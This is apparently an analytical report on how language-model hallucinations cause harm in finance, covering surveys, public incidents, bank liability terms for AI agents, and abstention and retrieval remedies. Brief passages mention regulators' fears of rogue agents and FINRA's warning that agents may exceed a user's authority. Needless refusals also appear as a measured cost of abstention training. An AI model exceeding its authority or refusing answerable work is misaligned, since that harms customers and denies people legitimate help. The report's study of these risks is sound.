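Professionals usually check a language model's work before a client sees it. In September 2026, Macabacus, which makes software for building financial models and presentations, published a survey of how well these checks work. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that 62% of respondents believed an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year, while the other 38% were confident that none had.

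Randall writes that 46% of the 62% chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed". These respondents, about 29% of the total, were reporting a suspicion rather than a known error. The rest of the 62%, about a third of all respondents, may have known of a particular error. However, the 46% might be a share of everyone surveyed, since 46% and 38% would leave 16% for a third answer. In that case, only about one respondent in six would have known of an error.

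The survey measures how many respondents reported errors, not how many errors occurred or how many firms had them. Respondents could include a wrong formula or an old logo as well as an invented figure, and one mistake in a shared presentation could produce several positive answers. Randall's headline refers to "most finance firms", but Macabacus has 75,000 users at 3,000 firms, an average of 25 each, so many respondents may be colleagues. The headline of the press release, Macabacus' *62% of financial services professionals* (2026), mentions only errors that reached a client and omits those that reached internal decision-makers. The release gives the number of users but not the number who replied.

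Macabacus sells AI-powered review tools, and the survey supports the case for buying them. Some of the other answers are more informative because they describe what respondents do rather than what they suspect. For example, 85% spend at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated models and documents before a client receives them. Only 23% of firms have a full set of safeguards, which Macabacus defines as approved tools, accuracy checks, brand checks and a structured review.

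AI had also made 43% of analysts and associates more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of the vice presidents and directors who review their work. This may be because reviewers see more of the errors or because they use the tools less.

### Did a fifth of Americans lose money?

The most often repeated figure about consumer losses comes from a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by Pearl.com, an online platform for professional services. According to the Ohio Society of CPAs' *Poll* (2025), 20% of respondents had acted on financial advice from AI, and 19% had lost $100 or more by doing so. Among Generation Z, the youngest adults, the figure was 27%.

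It is unclear whether the 19% is a share of all respondents or only of those who took the advice. Kessel (2025), in *Nearly 1 in 5 People Who Took Financial Advice from AI*, uses the narrower group in the headline, but the summary below it refers to "19% of Americans". The difference is large:

- If the 19% covers everyone, 380 of the 2,000 people lost money. Only 400 had acted on AI advice, so 95% of them would have lost at least $100.
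- If it covers only those who acted, 76 people lost money, which is 3.8% of everyone surveyed.

A loss rate of 95% is hard to believe, though it is just possible if the 20% figure covers only the previous six months and the losses cover a longer period. Some of Pearl's other percentages are also hard to reconcile, since 21% of respondents said they were buying cryptocurrencies on AI's suggestion, slightly more than the 20% who had acted on any financial advice from it.

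A Gallup poll from spring 2026 also casts doubt on the 19% figure. About one in five Americans who had sought financial advice in the past year had turned to AI (Fortune, 2026). That must be less than one in five of all adults, so it is unlikely that 19% of all adults had already lost money this way by September 2025, when Pearl's results came out. But surveys disagree widely about how many people use AI for money matters, and Gallup's question covered only one year. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) still repeated the figure ten months after Pearl's survey.

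The 19% would not measure hallucination even if its denominator were clear. Pearl let respondents decide what counted as bad advice and did not ask how they lost the money. A respondent could answer yes after buying a share on a chatbot's suggestion and seeing the price fall, although a bad forecast is not a hallucination. The survey would also miss anyone who never discovered that they had overpaid tax because of a rule the chatbot invented. Pearl also has a commercial reason to publicise the losses, since people who distrust free chatbots are potential customers for its services.

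Other surveys asked about benefits as well as harm. NerdWallet, a personal finance website, commissioned a poll of more than 2,000 Americans, of whom 496 had used a chatbot for questions about their own finances. Of these users, 39% said it had helped their finances and 29% said it had hurt them. Those who reported harm were about 144 people, or roughly 7% of everyone polled. In a survey by Intuit Credit Karma, reported by Fortune (2025), 80% of younger users said that AI advice had helped, yet more than half had also made a bad decision.

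### Errors that became public

The most complete record of someone relying on a chatbot's invented rule involves an airline rather than a bank. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that Jake Moffatt consulted Air Canada's chatbot after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada had no such policy and refused his claim. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable and ordered it to pay. A bank's chatbot could just as easily invent a refund rule for an overdraft fee.

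Large accounting and consulting firms have also published invented material. In October 2025 KPMG released a report on how businesses use AI agents. According to Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*, the firm withdrew it in June 2026 after the Swiss bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said that its claims about their use of AI were untrue. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, attributed the errors to hallucination. Sherman (2026), in *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*, also mentions mangled citations. Neither account identifies anyone who lost money because of the false claims.

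Umesh (2026), citing the *Financial Times* in *PwC AI reports tainted by hallucination errors*, writes that PwC's reports on AI and electric vehicles also contained fabricated citations, misattributed material and unverifiable information. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, Deloitte cited several fake studies, with real researchers' names attached, in a paid report for a Canadian provincial government about a shortage of nurses and doctors. Whether the government made a worse decision as a result is unknown.

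There is less evidence about individual savers. Sarah Coles of AJ Bell, a British investment platform, said some advisers had heard from clients who had received odd suggestions from AI and wanted to know whether they had already done themselves damage. Her remark appears in 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Financial Times*' coverage of Saturn's test. The remark includes no names, amounts or number of clients.

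None of these cases is a confirmed example of an invented figure that entered a company's accounts, moved a share price or cost an investor a known sum. They come from press coverage, and a systematic search of court and tax tribunal records might find such examples. These cases show that hallucinations have got past checks at large professional firms, but not how often this happens or what it costs.

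### Why most errors would leave no record

An error becomes a public incident only if someone notices it, traces it to a model and makes it known. Suppose 1,000 AI-generated errors reach clients. If clients or staff notice 10% of them, trace 30% of those to a model and publicize 10% of the traced errors, the public learns of three. These percentages are invented, but even generous ones would leave most errors unknown to the public. Firms also have good reason to correct a client's report quietly.

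Losses from bad personal financial advice can take years to appear. A finance professor writing for Live Science imagines Suzy, who asks a chatbot about her retirement. The answer does not account for her spouse being younger and in poor health, which can change the best time to claim a state pension. It also suggests moving her savings in a way that raises her health insurance premiums two years later. She may never connect the higher premiums with the chatbot's advice, or learn how much a better plan would have paid her.

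Some errors are also much easier to find. Anyone can search for the title of a cited study, and UBS knew at once that a claim about it was false. This may be why fake citations and false claims about named organisations make up most of the public cases. If an analyst's private memo gives the valve maker's operating cash flow as €64 million instead of €47 million, a reader has to open the cash flow statement to find the mistake, and if the fund then loses money on the shares, its managers may blame the market.

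## Why an unfounded answer can do more harm in finance

The claim that hallucination is "especially perilous" in finance depends mostly on reasoning, because there is no confirmed case of an invented figure costing an investor a known sum. The argument has several premises, but Wang and colleagues mentioned only the need for precision. Small numerical errors can reverse a decision, and a false figure looks like a true one. People rely on fluent answers and carry the figures into later calculations. Firms that use similar models may be wrong at the same time, and some losses are permanent.

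These premises affect different parts of the expected loss from a figure that a model supplies:

$$\text{expected loss} = p\,(1-d)\,L$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the figure is false, $d$ is the probability that someone catches a false figure before acting on it, and $L$ is the loss if nobody does. Benchmarks give rough estimates of $p$. The argument that unfounded answers do more harm in finance is that $d$ is low or $L$ is high, which can vary by task.

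### A false breach of a loan agreement

Loan agreements often limit a company's debt relative to its earnings. A common measure divides net debt (borrowings minus cash) by EBITDA, which is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Suppose a company has net debt of $1,240 million and EBITDA of $310 million, and its loan agreement limits the ratio to 4.25. The ratio is 4.0, so the company complies. If a model generates an unfounded EBITDA figure of $280 million, the ratio becomes 4.43 and the company appears to have broken the agreement.

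The invented figure is only 9.7% too low, which is within the 10% margin that Shah and colleagues allowed for revenue.

The effect of an error depends on how close the company is to its limit. If the true ratio is $R$ and the limit is $M$, a false breach appears when the model understates EBITDA by more than

$$1 - \frac{R}{M}$$

A company with a ratio of 4.0 and a limit of 4.25 is 5.9% below the limit. At a ratio of 2.0 the gap is 52.9%, and an error of 9.7% would not take the company past the limit. The premise therefore holds for decisions near a threshold, which include many loan tests, credit ratings and tax allowances, but not for financial figures in general.

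A lender would probably discover the false breach quickly. Borrowers usually calculate the ratio themselves and send the lender a signed certificate, and a company wrongly accused of a breach will object. The opposite error is more dangerous. If EBITDA is $280 million but the model outputs $310 million, the lender overlooks a real breach, and the company has little reason to point it out. The company also won't correct a fund manager who sells its bonds because of a false breach in an internal memo.

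### False figures in later calculations

An invented EBITDA of $280 million can have the right number of digits and the right currency, and it may be close to the previous year's figure. A reader can't tell from the number alone whether it came from a filing. A model that has learned the usual size of such figures will invent more convincing ones than a model that hasn't.

But financial figures have to agree with one another, so they give a reader more to check than most prose does. EBITDA should equal operating profit plus depreciation and amortisation. The valve maker's invented operating cash flow of €64 million does not match the €47 million implied by its profit, depreciation and extra stock. A reader who does that sum will find the error, even though the invented figure looks normal.

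If nobody does the sum, later calculations can magnify the error. Suppose an analyst values the indebted company at eight times EBITDA and subtracts its net debt to find what the shares are worth:

| | True EBITDA | Invented EBITDA |
|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | $310m | $280m |
| Value of the whole company, at eight times EBITDA | $2,480m | $2,240m |
| Net debt | $1,240m | $1,240m |
| Value of the shares | $1,240m | $1,000m |

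An error of 9.7% in EBITDA has become an error of 19.4% in the value of the shares, because the debt stays the same while the value of the company falls. Other calculations, such as averages, shrink errors. A $30 million mistake about one of 100 companies moves their average by only $0.3 million. In a spreadsheet with live formulas, correcting the EBITDA also corrects everything calculated from it. A written report doesn't update itself, so an author who fixes one table may leave the false conclusion in the summary.

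### One wrong figure in fifty

A low error rate per figure can still produce many faulty reports. If each figure has a 2% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among $n$ figures is

$$1-(1-0.02)^n$$

If a model gets 2% of figures wrong and the errors are independent, a report with 50 figures has a 64% chance of containing at least one error. Claude Sonnet 4 failed on 4.4% of figures in the *FAITH* test, which would raise that chance to 89%, though some of those failures were probably unit errors rather than invented figures.

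Real errors often occur together. For example, a model that reads the wrong column of a table gets every figure it takes from that column wrong. The next table varies how the errors cluster but keeps the error rate at 2% per figure, so every version averages one wrong figure per report.

| How errors occur | Chance of at least one error | Average number of wrong figures in a report that has any |
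|---|---|---|
| Independently | 64% | 1.6 |
| In ten groups of five, with each group all right or all wrong | 18% | 5.5 |
| All 50 figures right or all wrong | 2% | 50 |

Correlation therefore makes faulty reports less common, but each one contains more errors. It also makes them easier to catch by comparing a sample of figures with the source. A reviewer who checks ten of the 50 figures at random has a 20% chance of finding an error if one figure is wrong, but a 69% chance of finding at least one if a group of five is wrong. Checking whether the figures add up is much less useful, because a column of last year's figures also adds up.

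The 64% is also a poor measure of harm, because most figures in a report do not affect any decision. A wrong figure in the background section does less harm than a wrong EBITDA in a loan test.

### Whether people notice bad advice

People may trust an adviser more even when its advice is worse. In the laboratory study *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), participants made better investment decisions with a language model that considered their preferences than with one that did not, but they could not tell the two apart. The researchers also gave two advisers different personalities, without telling the participants. Participants trusted the extroverted adviser more than the conscientious one, although it gave worse advice.

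This is good evidence that the manner of advice can outweigh its quality. However, it concerns how well investments suit a person, and a reader might spot a false EBITDA more easily than a poor match between a share and a saver's preferences.

People notice some errors. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), a pilot study from before ChatGPT, participants followed correct AI recommendations more often than incorrect ones, even when the system gave no explanation, but they still followed many incorrect ones. When the system explained its recommendations by pointing to features of the case, participants followed the incorrect ones 62.5% of the time on average. These explanations did not appear to make them more sceptical.

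Talking to a model can also make people's financial beliefs more accurate. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) reports three preregistered studies in which models designed to correct financial misconceptions did so durably. Discussing a misconception with a model that was told only to discuss it worked no better than reflecting on it alone, and undirected conversations could entrench it. Participants also found answers less credible when the answers were too basic for their level of financial knowledge. This suggests that they did not accept everything the model wrote, but an answer pitched at the right level can still contain a false figure.

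Experiments on tone and source are less relevant to hallucination. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports an experiment in which 285 Americans rated advice written in the style of an AI model, an expert or an online community. Participants saw the correct source, a false source or no source. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), apparently based on the same participants, adds that the scenarios varied in how much was at stake and how easily a reader could verify the advice. Both factors are relevant to harm, but every version of the advice contained the same facts and figures, so the ratings cannot show whether readers would notice false information. The participants scored 2.66 out of 3 on a test of financial literacy, which may not be typical of people who ask a chatbot about money.

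*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a trial of ways to prevent misplaced reliance on language models, has a better design for that purpose. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again. They earned a bonus for correct answers at both stages. According to the paper, showing the advice alongside the question can inflate measured over-reliance, because people have less reason to think for themselves. The tasks were law-school reasoning questions and numerical estimates, not financial questions. A financial version could give analysts an income statement and a mixture of real and invented figures.

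Such a test would have to measure what a warning does to reliance on right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 95 right answers and five wrong ones, and users accept 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. A warning lowers these shares to 80% and 40%:

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 3 | 2 |
| Right answers rejected | 9.5 | 19 |

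With these invented percentages, users reject 9.5 more right answers for each mistake the warning prevents. That is worthwhile if rejecting an answer means spending a minute with the filing and a mistake costs a client thousands of dollars, but not if the user rejects correct advice and does something worse instead. A notice such as "AI can make mistakes" appears beside every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check.

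### Reviewers of a model that is usually right

Banks usually have a person review a model's work, but a reviewer who rarely finds a mistake may stop looking carefully. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders and industry observers are starting to worry about this, which they call automation complacency. Their worry doesn't show how many errors reviewers miss.

Reviewers may be more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, because few people can stay attentive for hours when nearly everything they check is right. Suppose checking a figure takes one minute. If 2% of figures are wrong, a careful reviewer finds an error every 50 minutes on average. If a better model gets only 0.2% wrong, the average rises to more than eight hours.

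Better models should still reduce the number of errors that get through review, unless firms change how they use the models. If an old model gets 5% of figures wrong and reviewers catch 80% of these errors, 1% of all figures are still wrong after review. If a new model gets 1% wrong, the final error rate would be the same even if reviewers stopped checking, and it would fall to 0.6% if they still caught 40% of the errors.

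Complacency can therefore cancel most of the benefit of a better model, but it usually leaves a firm worse off only when something else also changes. The firm might give the model ten times as many reports to write, or stop reviewing the kinds of work in which the model is least reliable. A low average error rate could encourage both changes.

### Checks against filings and ledgers

The best objection to this argument is that finance has unusually good ways to catch false figures. A listed company's EBITDA or its components are in a public filing, and an analyst can compare them with the model's answer in a minute or two. Companies reconcile their ledgers with bank statements, auditors test samples of transactions, and large payments often need a second person's approval. These controls existed long before language models because people also misread columns and mistype numbers, and a check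 that catches a mistyped $280 million also catches an invented one.

The objection is strongest for reported figures in work that a firm reviews, and weaker when the evidence is missing. An analyst can confirm a correct figure by finding one line in one document, but to confirm that a figure has no support, they may have to search the entire report, its notes, and perhaps earlier filings. The figures that most need checking therefore take the longest to check, unless the model cites a page and the figure isn't on it.

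It also does not cover much of the advice that consumers seek. A saver who asks about a pension rule has no ledger to check the answer against, and may not know which government page to consult. Even within firms, the controls probably miss some errors, as Macabacus' survey suggests. But the survey gives no value for $d$, because it could not show how many errors the controls had caught.

### Many firms with the same error

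When investors make unrelated mistakes, some value a company too highly and others too low, so much of the error cancels out. Shared mistakes do not cancel. Suppose $N$ firms estimate the same company's earnings, each firm's error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and any two firms' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The standard deviation of their average error is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}}$$

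With 100 firms and individual errors of 10%, the average is typically off by 1% if the errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by 7.1%, and adding more firms barely reduces that error.

How often different language models produce the same hallucination is much less certain. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 made the same mistake about the price of a shopping centre in the *FAITH* test, but the three assistants asked about "PGGB" each gave a different wrong answer. Models may be more likely to make the same error when they misread the same document than when they make something up without one, but two examples are too few to establish this. Two firms using the same model can also get different answers because they word their questions differently.

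Other investors might also correct a shared error. If a hundred funds sold the indebted company's bonds because of a false EBITDA, anyone who read the filing could buy them cheaply, which would push the price back up. That correction might come too late if the funds sold quickly, or not at all if everyone who read the filings used the same model.

Financial supervisors are concerned about AI, but mainly for reasons other than unfounded answers. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three top American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have questioned banks about advanced models and whether they can control autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Sources describe fears of cyberattacks and rogue agents, meaning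 AI systems that take harmful actions on their own. Supervisors are also paying more attention to banks' dependence on outside technology providers. This is closer to the risk of shared errors, since many banks buy from the same few companies, but the concern is still about suppliers and provides no evidence that several banks have acted on the same invented figure.

### Payments that nobody can reverse

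A false figure in a memo does damage only when someone acts on it. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for a user, can act on such a figure without anyone reading it first.

Some payments are final. Wells Fargo customers cannot cancel or amend an instant bill payment after sending it, under the version of the bank's *Online Access Agreement* that precedes its November 2026 changes. The payee typically has the money within seconds and does not have to return it, even if the customer entered the wrong amount or chose the wrong payee. A single payment can be as large as $50,000.

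The same agreement allows these payments only in response to a payee's request, and only up to the amount requested. An agent that misread a $400 bill as $4,000 could not overpay it this way, though it could pay the wrong bill. Transfers to accounts elsewhere have less protection. The bank may rely on the account number alone, even if the name does not match. It will make reasonable efforts to reverse a mistaken instruction, but the customer accepts full responsibility for losses from the error.

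Most financial losses are losses of money, which a firm can choose to repay or a court can order someone to repay. A bank can refund a customer, and a fund can buy back the bonds it sold by paying the price difference and fees. The harm is harder to repair when someone misses a deadline or loses savings they need to live on until they are repaid.

### Who bears the loss

A professional firm remains responsible when its staff use a model. In the United States, investment advisers owe clients a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the clients' interest, and brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA states that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Its Rule 3110 requires each member firm to have a supervisory system suited to its business, and a firm that uses AI for supervision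 may need to consider how accurate the model is.

FINRA also suggests that firms test models before using them, log prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and have people check for errors. It says firms "may want to consider" these steps, so firms have a binding duty to supervise but can largely choose how. It warns that agents may exceed the user's authority and that long chains of steps can be hard to trace. A firm that cannot trace the steps will struggle to find where a false figure entered.

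*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite.

Someone who asks a general chatbot for advice usually has no adviser or broker who owes them these duties. The tribunal ruling against Air Canada concerned the company's own chatbot, and the legal position is different when customers use their own AI agents to deal with a bank.

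In November 2026 several news outlets, citing *Wired*, reported that American banks were making customers liable for those agents' mistakes. Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna* that under Wells Fargo's new terms, effective 24 November, the bank treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own and has no duty to check whether the agent had permission. The customer is responsible even if the agent exceeds its instructions. A customer who withdraws an agent's access must keep proof and remains liable until the bank has been told.

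The banks' documents largely support this. Wells Fargo's customer summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, is a little softer, saying that requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* for its website address errors more explicitly, making anyone who uses an agent there responsible for unintended actions and for mistakes that result from its "incorrect interpretation or implementation of your instructions". If a customer told an agent to pay a bill and the agent invented the amount, this clause would appear to put the loss on the customer.

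Other banks made similar changes. Colliander writes that under Citi's terms, customers bear the loss even if an outside tool is hacked or leaks their login details, but that these terms do not cover Citi's own agents. PNC also changed its terms, and Bank of America warned customers against giving agents their login details. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, argued that AI developers should share responsibility for transaction errors. Making only customers pay gives them the strongest reason to be careful, even though developers are better able to reduce hallucinations.

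The banks' contract terms apply only as far as the law allows. A federal rule, Regulation E, limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers. If a bank card is stolen, the limit is generally $50 if the customer reports the theft within two business days. But a transfer made by someone the customer gave access to generally counts as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. Colliander notes that neither courts nor regulators have decided whether an AI agent counts as such a person.

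Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial lawyers expect agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks were unfairly shifting liability to customers. Few people use such agents so far. The new terms show that banks consider the risk large enough to assign in advance, but not how often agents make costly mistakes.

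### Medicine and law

The word "especially" implies a comparison that Wang and colleagues did not make. Medicine is the hardest case for their claim. Doctors also use numerical thresholds, and a false kidney test result can lead to the wrong dose just as a false EBITDA figure can lead to the wrong lending decision. The patient may die, which no later correction can undo. Doctors and pharmacists check prescriptions, but they cannot look up a patient's symptoms in a public filing. Medicine is more dangerous than finance when measured by the size and permanence of the worst loss to one person.

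Law is a closer comparison. An invented precedent can lose a case or expose a client to a penalty, and a missed deadline can end a claim for good. A citation, like an EBITDA figure, is easy to look up, and in court the opposing side has a strong reason to do so. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over cases that ChatGPT had invented, after the other side's lawyers could not find them. An analyst's private memo has no opponent to check it, and neither does a contract that both sides drafted with the same model.

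Finance differs from other fields more in how errors spread than in how severe a single error can be. One false number can enter a valuation, a loan test and an automatic payment within minutes, and investors who never saw the model's answer can lose money when others trade on it. Hallucination is therefore especially dangerous in finance when decisions are automated or lightly checked and the figures are near a threshold. It mostly wastes time when an analyst copies a figure from a model and then checks it against the filing.

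## Trials of remedies: abstention training, retrieval, tools and error detection

A firm can train a model to abstain, give it the facts it lacks, or try to flag its wrong answers before anyone uses them. Most trials of these remedies deal with unfamiliar facts or missing evidence. *FinGPT* addressed an unfamiliar task by recasting the training tasks to resemble it, which works only if the developer knows the new task in advance.

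### Training a model to abstain

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and Lin (2023) described an early method for training a model to decline questions beyond its knowledge. They identified these questions by comparing what the model knew with the answers in its tuning data, then tuned it to decline them. They report that the tuned model answered known questions better and abstained on unknown ones. They call abstention a "meta-skill" because it carried over to datasets outside the tuning data.

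Later work mostly uses reinforcement learning, where an ordinary right-or-wrong reward works against abstention. *TruthRL* (2025) explains why by comparing an abstention and a hallucination in response to the same question. A right-or-wrong reward scores both −1, so training favours neither. A three-way reward scores the abstention 0 and the hallucination −1, which puts the abstention half a point above the pair's average and the hallucination half a point below, so training favours abstaining. In the experiments, the right-or-wrong reward quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while the three-way reward preserved it.

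Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, applied the idea to missing evidence. They wanted the model to name what was missing as well as abstain. They started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, and tuned it on 4,600 worked responses written by DeepSeek-V3. They then used reinforcement learning on a mixture of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions, with these rewards:

| Question | Response | Reward |
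|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Right answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | Abstention | −1 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |
| Unanswerable | Abstention that misidentifies what is missing | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Abstention that correctly identifies what is missing | 1 |

On an answerable question, a wrong answer scores better than an abstention. The rewards therefore suit cases where an analyst supplies the wrong page, but they do not teach a model to abstain when it has forgotten a fact. If a question about the valve maker's 2011 dividend were labelled answerable in the training data, a model that had forgotten the figure would score better by guessing than by abstaining.

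The next table gives results on a test of about 2,900 questions, most of them from the same collections as the tuning examples.

| Version of the model | Right, share of answerable questions | Needless abstentions, share of answerable questions | Abstentions, share of unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Before training, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% |
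| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| Abstain-R1 with no penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |

Five examples in the prompt produced most of the gain in abstention without any training. Abstain-R1 still did better on all three measures, but a firm could try the examples first at almost no cost.

Liang and colleagues describe the increase in needless abstentions as modest because they compare Abstain-R1 with the original model. The increase looks much larger when Abstain-R1 is compared with the version trained without unanswerable questions. Suppose an analyst asks 100 questions, ten of which have no answer in the documents. At the rates in the table, that version gives about 61 right answers and 38 wrong or unfounded ones. Abstain-R1 gives about 51 right answers and 23 wrong or unfounded ones, and needlessly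 declines 18 questions. It avoids 15 wrong or unfounded answers but loses nine right ones. Removing the penalty for needless abstention avoids about six more wrong or unfounded answers but loses another ten right ones.

The gains were smaller on two collections that Liang and colleagues did not use in training. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1% on one and from 82.3% to 91.4% on the other. The tuning examples covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension, so the trial provides little evidence about company filings. *KARL* (2026) describes needless refusals and lost accuracy as common problems of methods that train models to abstain.

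### What a higher threshold costs

A developer can choose how confident a model should be before it answers. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $r$ for "I don't know". If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $2p-1$ on average, so it should answer when

$$p > \frac{1+r}{2}$$

They trained a separate copy of Qwen-3-4B-Instruct for each value of $r$ and tested it on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The threshold and the last column are calculated from their figures.

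| Reward for abstaining, $r$ | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% | 39% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% | 36% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% | 18% |

With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so the model had nothing to gain by abstaining at the lowest threshold, and it never abstained. Raising the threshold from 50% to 65% removed about 17 wrong answers per hundred questions but also about eight right ones. This is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one. That is probably true for an analyst who can look up the figure in two minutes, but leaving 41% of questions unanswered may be unacceptable to someone who needs an answer to every one.

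The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

To gain much from a threshold, a model must also be able to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Qwen could do this to some extent at the highest threshold. Answering every question with 60.6% accuracy would have earned it 0.21 points per question, less than the 0.3 for always abstaining. It earned about 0.50 by answering only the questions on which it was mostly right. Granite-3.3-2B, a smaller model that got about half the questions right, abstained on 78% of questions when $r$ was 0 and on all of them when $r$ was 0.3.

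Reinforcement learning also needs some abstentions to reward. Granite originally abstained on 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems, and on none after training with $r=-0.25$. Jha and colleagues then tuned it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version abstained on 39% of the problems. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and right answers from 46% to 35%.

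Jha and colleagues also tried R-Tuning, which trains a model to abstain on questions it had got wrong. On mathematics this did worse than placing the abstentions at random, answering 21.3% of questions correctly and 33.7% incorrectly. They blame the number of abstentions, which made up about 60% of the R-Tuning examples, twice the share in the random version. If they are right, the result need not contradict the earlier evidence that abstentions should match the gaps in a model's knowledge.

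### Retrieval, worked examples and DoLa

In 2023, Kang and Liu tested retrieval as a remedy for unfamiliar facts, using 192 financial acronyms, a set of stock symbols and 160 obscure financial terms. Their software searched Wikipedia for relevant text and put it in the prompt. They compared this with putting worked examples in the prompt and with DoLa, a method of choosing each token. DoLa favours tokens to which the model's later layers give a higher probability than its earlier layers do, on the assumption that later layers hold more factual knowledge.

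These are the results for Llama2-7B-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for conversation. The last column shows the share of statements in the model's explanations that the term's Wikipedia page supported.

| Method | Acronyms right | Stock symbols right | Supported statements about terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 74.8% | 16.5% | 64.7% |
| Worked examples | 77.1% | 20.0% | 67.0% |
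| DoLa | 61.8% | 17.6% | 65.4% |
| Retrieval | 90.8% | 69.3% | 90.5% |

Retrieval helped far more than the other methods, but the test favoured it. Kang and Liu took the acronyms from a Wikipedia list and scored the explanations against Wikipedia, which their software also searched. The stock symbols came from another website, and the model still got 30.7% of them wrong. A 13-billion-parameter version did no better, getting 31.5% wrong. This suggests that the search, rather than the size of the model, limited accuracy on symbols.

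Kang and Liu say DoLa performed poorly because it can only amplify knowledge the model already has. That is consistent with the stock symbol results, where accuracy barely changed, but it does not explain why accuracy fell by 13 percentage points on acronyms, where the model already knew about three quarters of the answers. DoLa lowered acronym accuracy in all four Llama 2 models tested, by 8.6 to 15.5 points.

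The study also included FinMA-7B, a version of the first Llama model that other researchers had tuned on five financial tasks. Llama recognised 40.5% of the acronyms and 14.3% of the stock symbols, while FinMA recognised 30.4% and 7.4%. In FinMA's explanations, 25.6% of statements were supported, compared with 46.3% in Llama's. Worked examples narrowed none of these gaps. Kang and Liu suggest that tuning on several financial tasks had made the model worse at following other instructions and adapting to new tasks, which would support *FinGPT*'s concern about unseen tasks. FinMA may also have forgotten facts, and the scores do not separate the two causes.

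### A query for a share price

Share prices are a good test of tools because no model can be expected to remember them all. Kang and Liu asked models for the highest and lowest prices of 70 shares on four dates in 2022, 560 questions in total. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 abstained on every question. Llama2-7B-chat always gave a price but was never exactly right, with an average error of $6,380.50.

Worked examples cut that error to $234.50, but the model still never gave the exact price. The examples were all prices of a single share, between about $9 and $12. They showed the model what a typical price looks like but did not supply the price it needed, so its wrong answers became more believable.

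For the tool test, Kang and Liu described a function that looks up a price from a stock symbol, a date and the word "highest" or "lowest". The model had to write the correct call. With one example in the prompt, Llama2-7B-chat wrote a valid call 99.8% of the time, and every valid call was correct. Without an example, 89.8% of its outputs were valid and 91.2% of those were correct, so about 82% of all its outputs were correct.

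The 100% score is for the query. Kang and Liu did not score an answer based on the returned price. Every question had the same form and included the stock symbol, so the model only had to copy three items into the right places. A customer is more likely to name the company, so the model would have to supply the symbol itself. Without retrieval, it matched symbols to the right companies only 16.5% of the time. A correctly written query with the wrong symbol returns a real price for another company's shares.

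### When the supplied evidence is wrong

Search software often misses the right passage, which greatly lowered GPT-5's accuracy in *Fin-RATE*. Models therefore also need training for failed searches. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) adapts abstention training to this problem. The tuning prompts include retrieved text, and the model learns to refuse whenever its own knowledge and that text together don't provide the answer.

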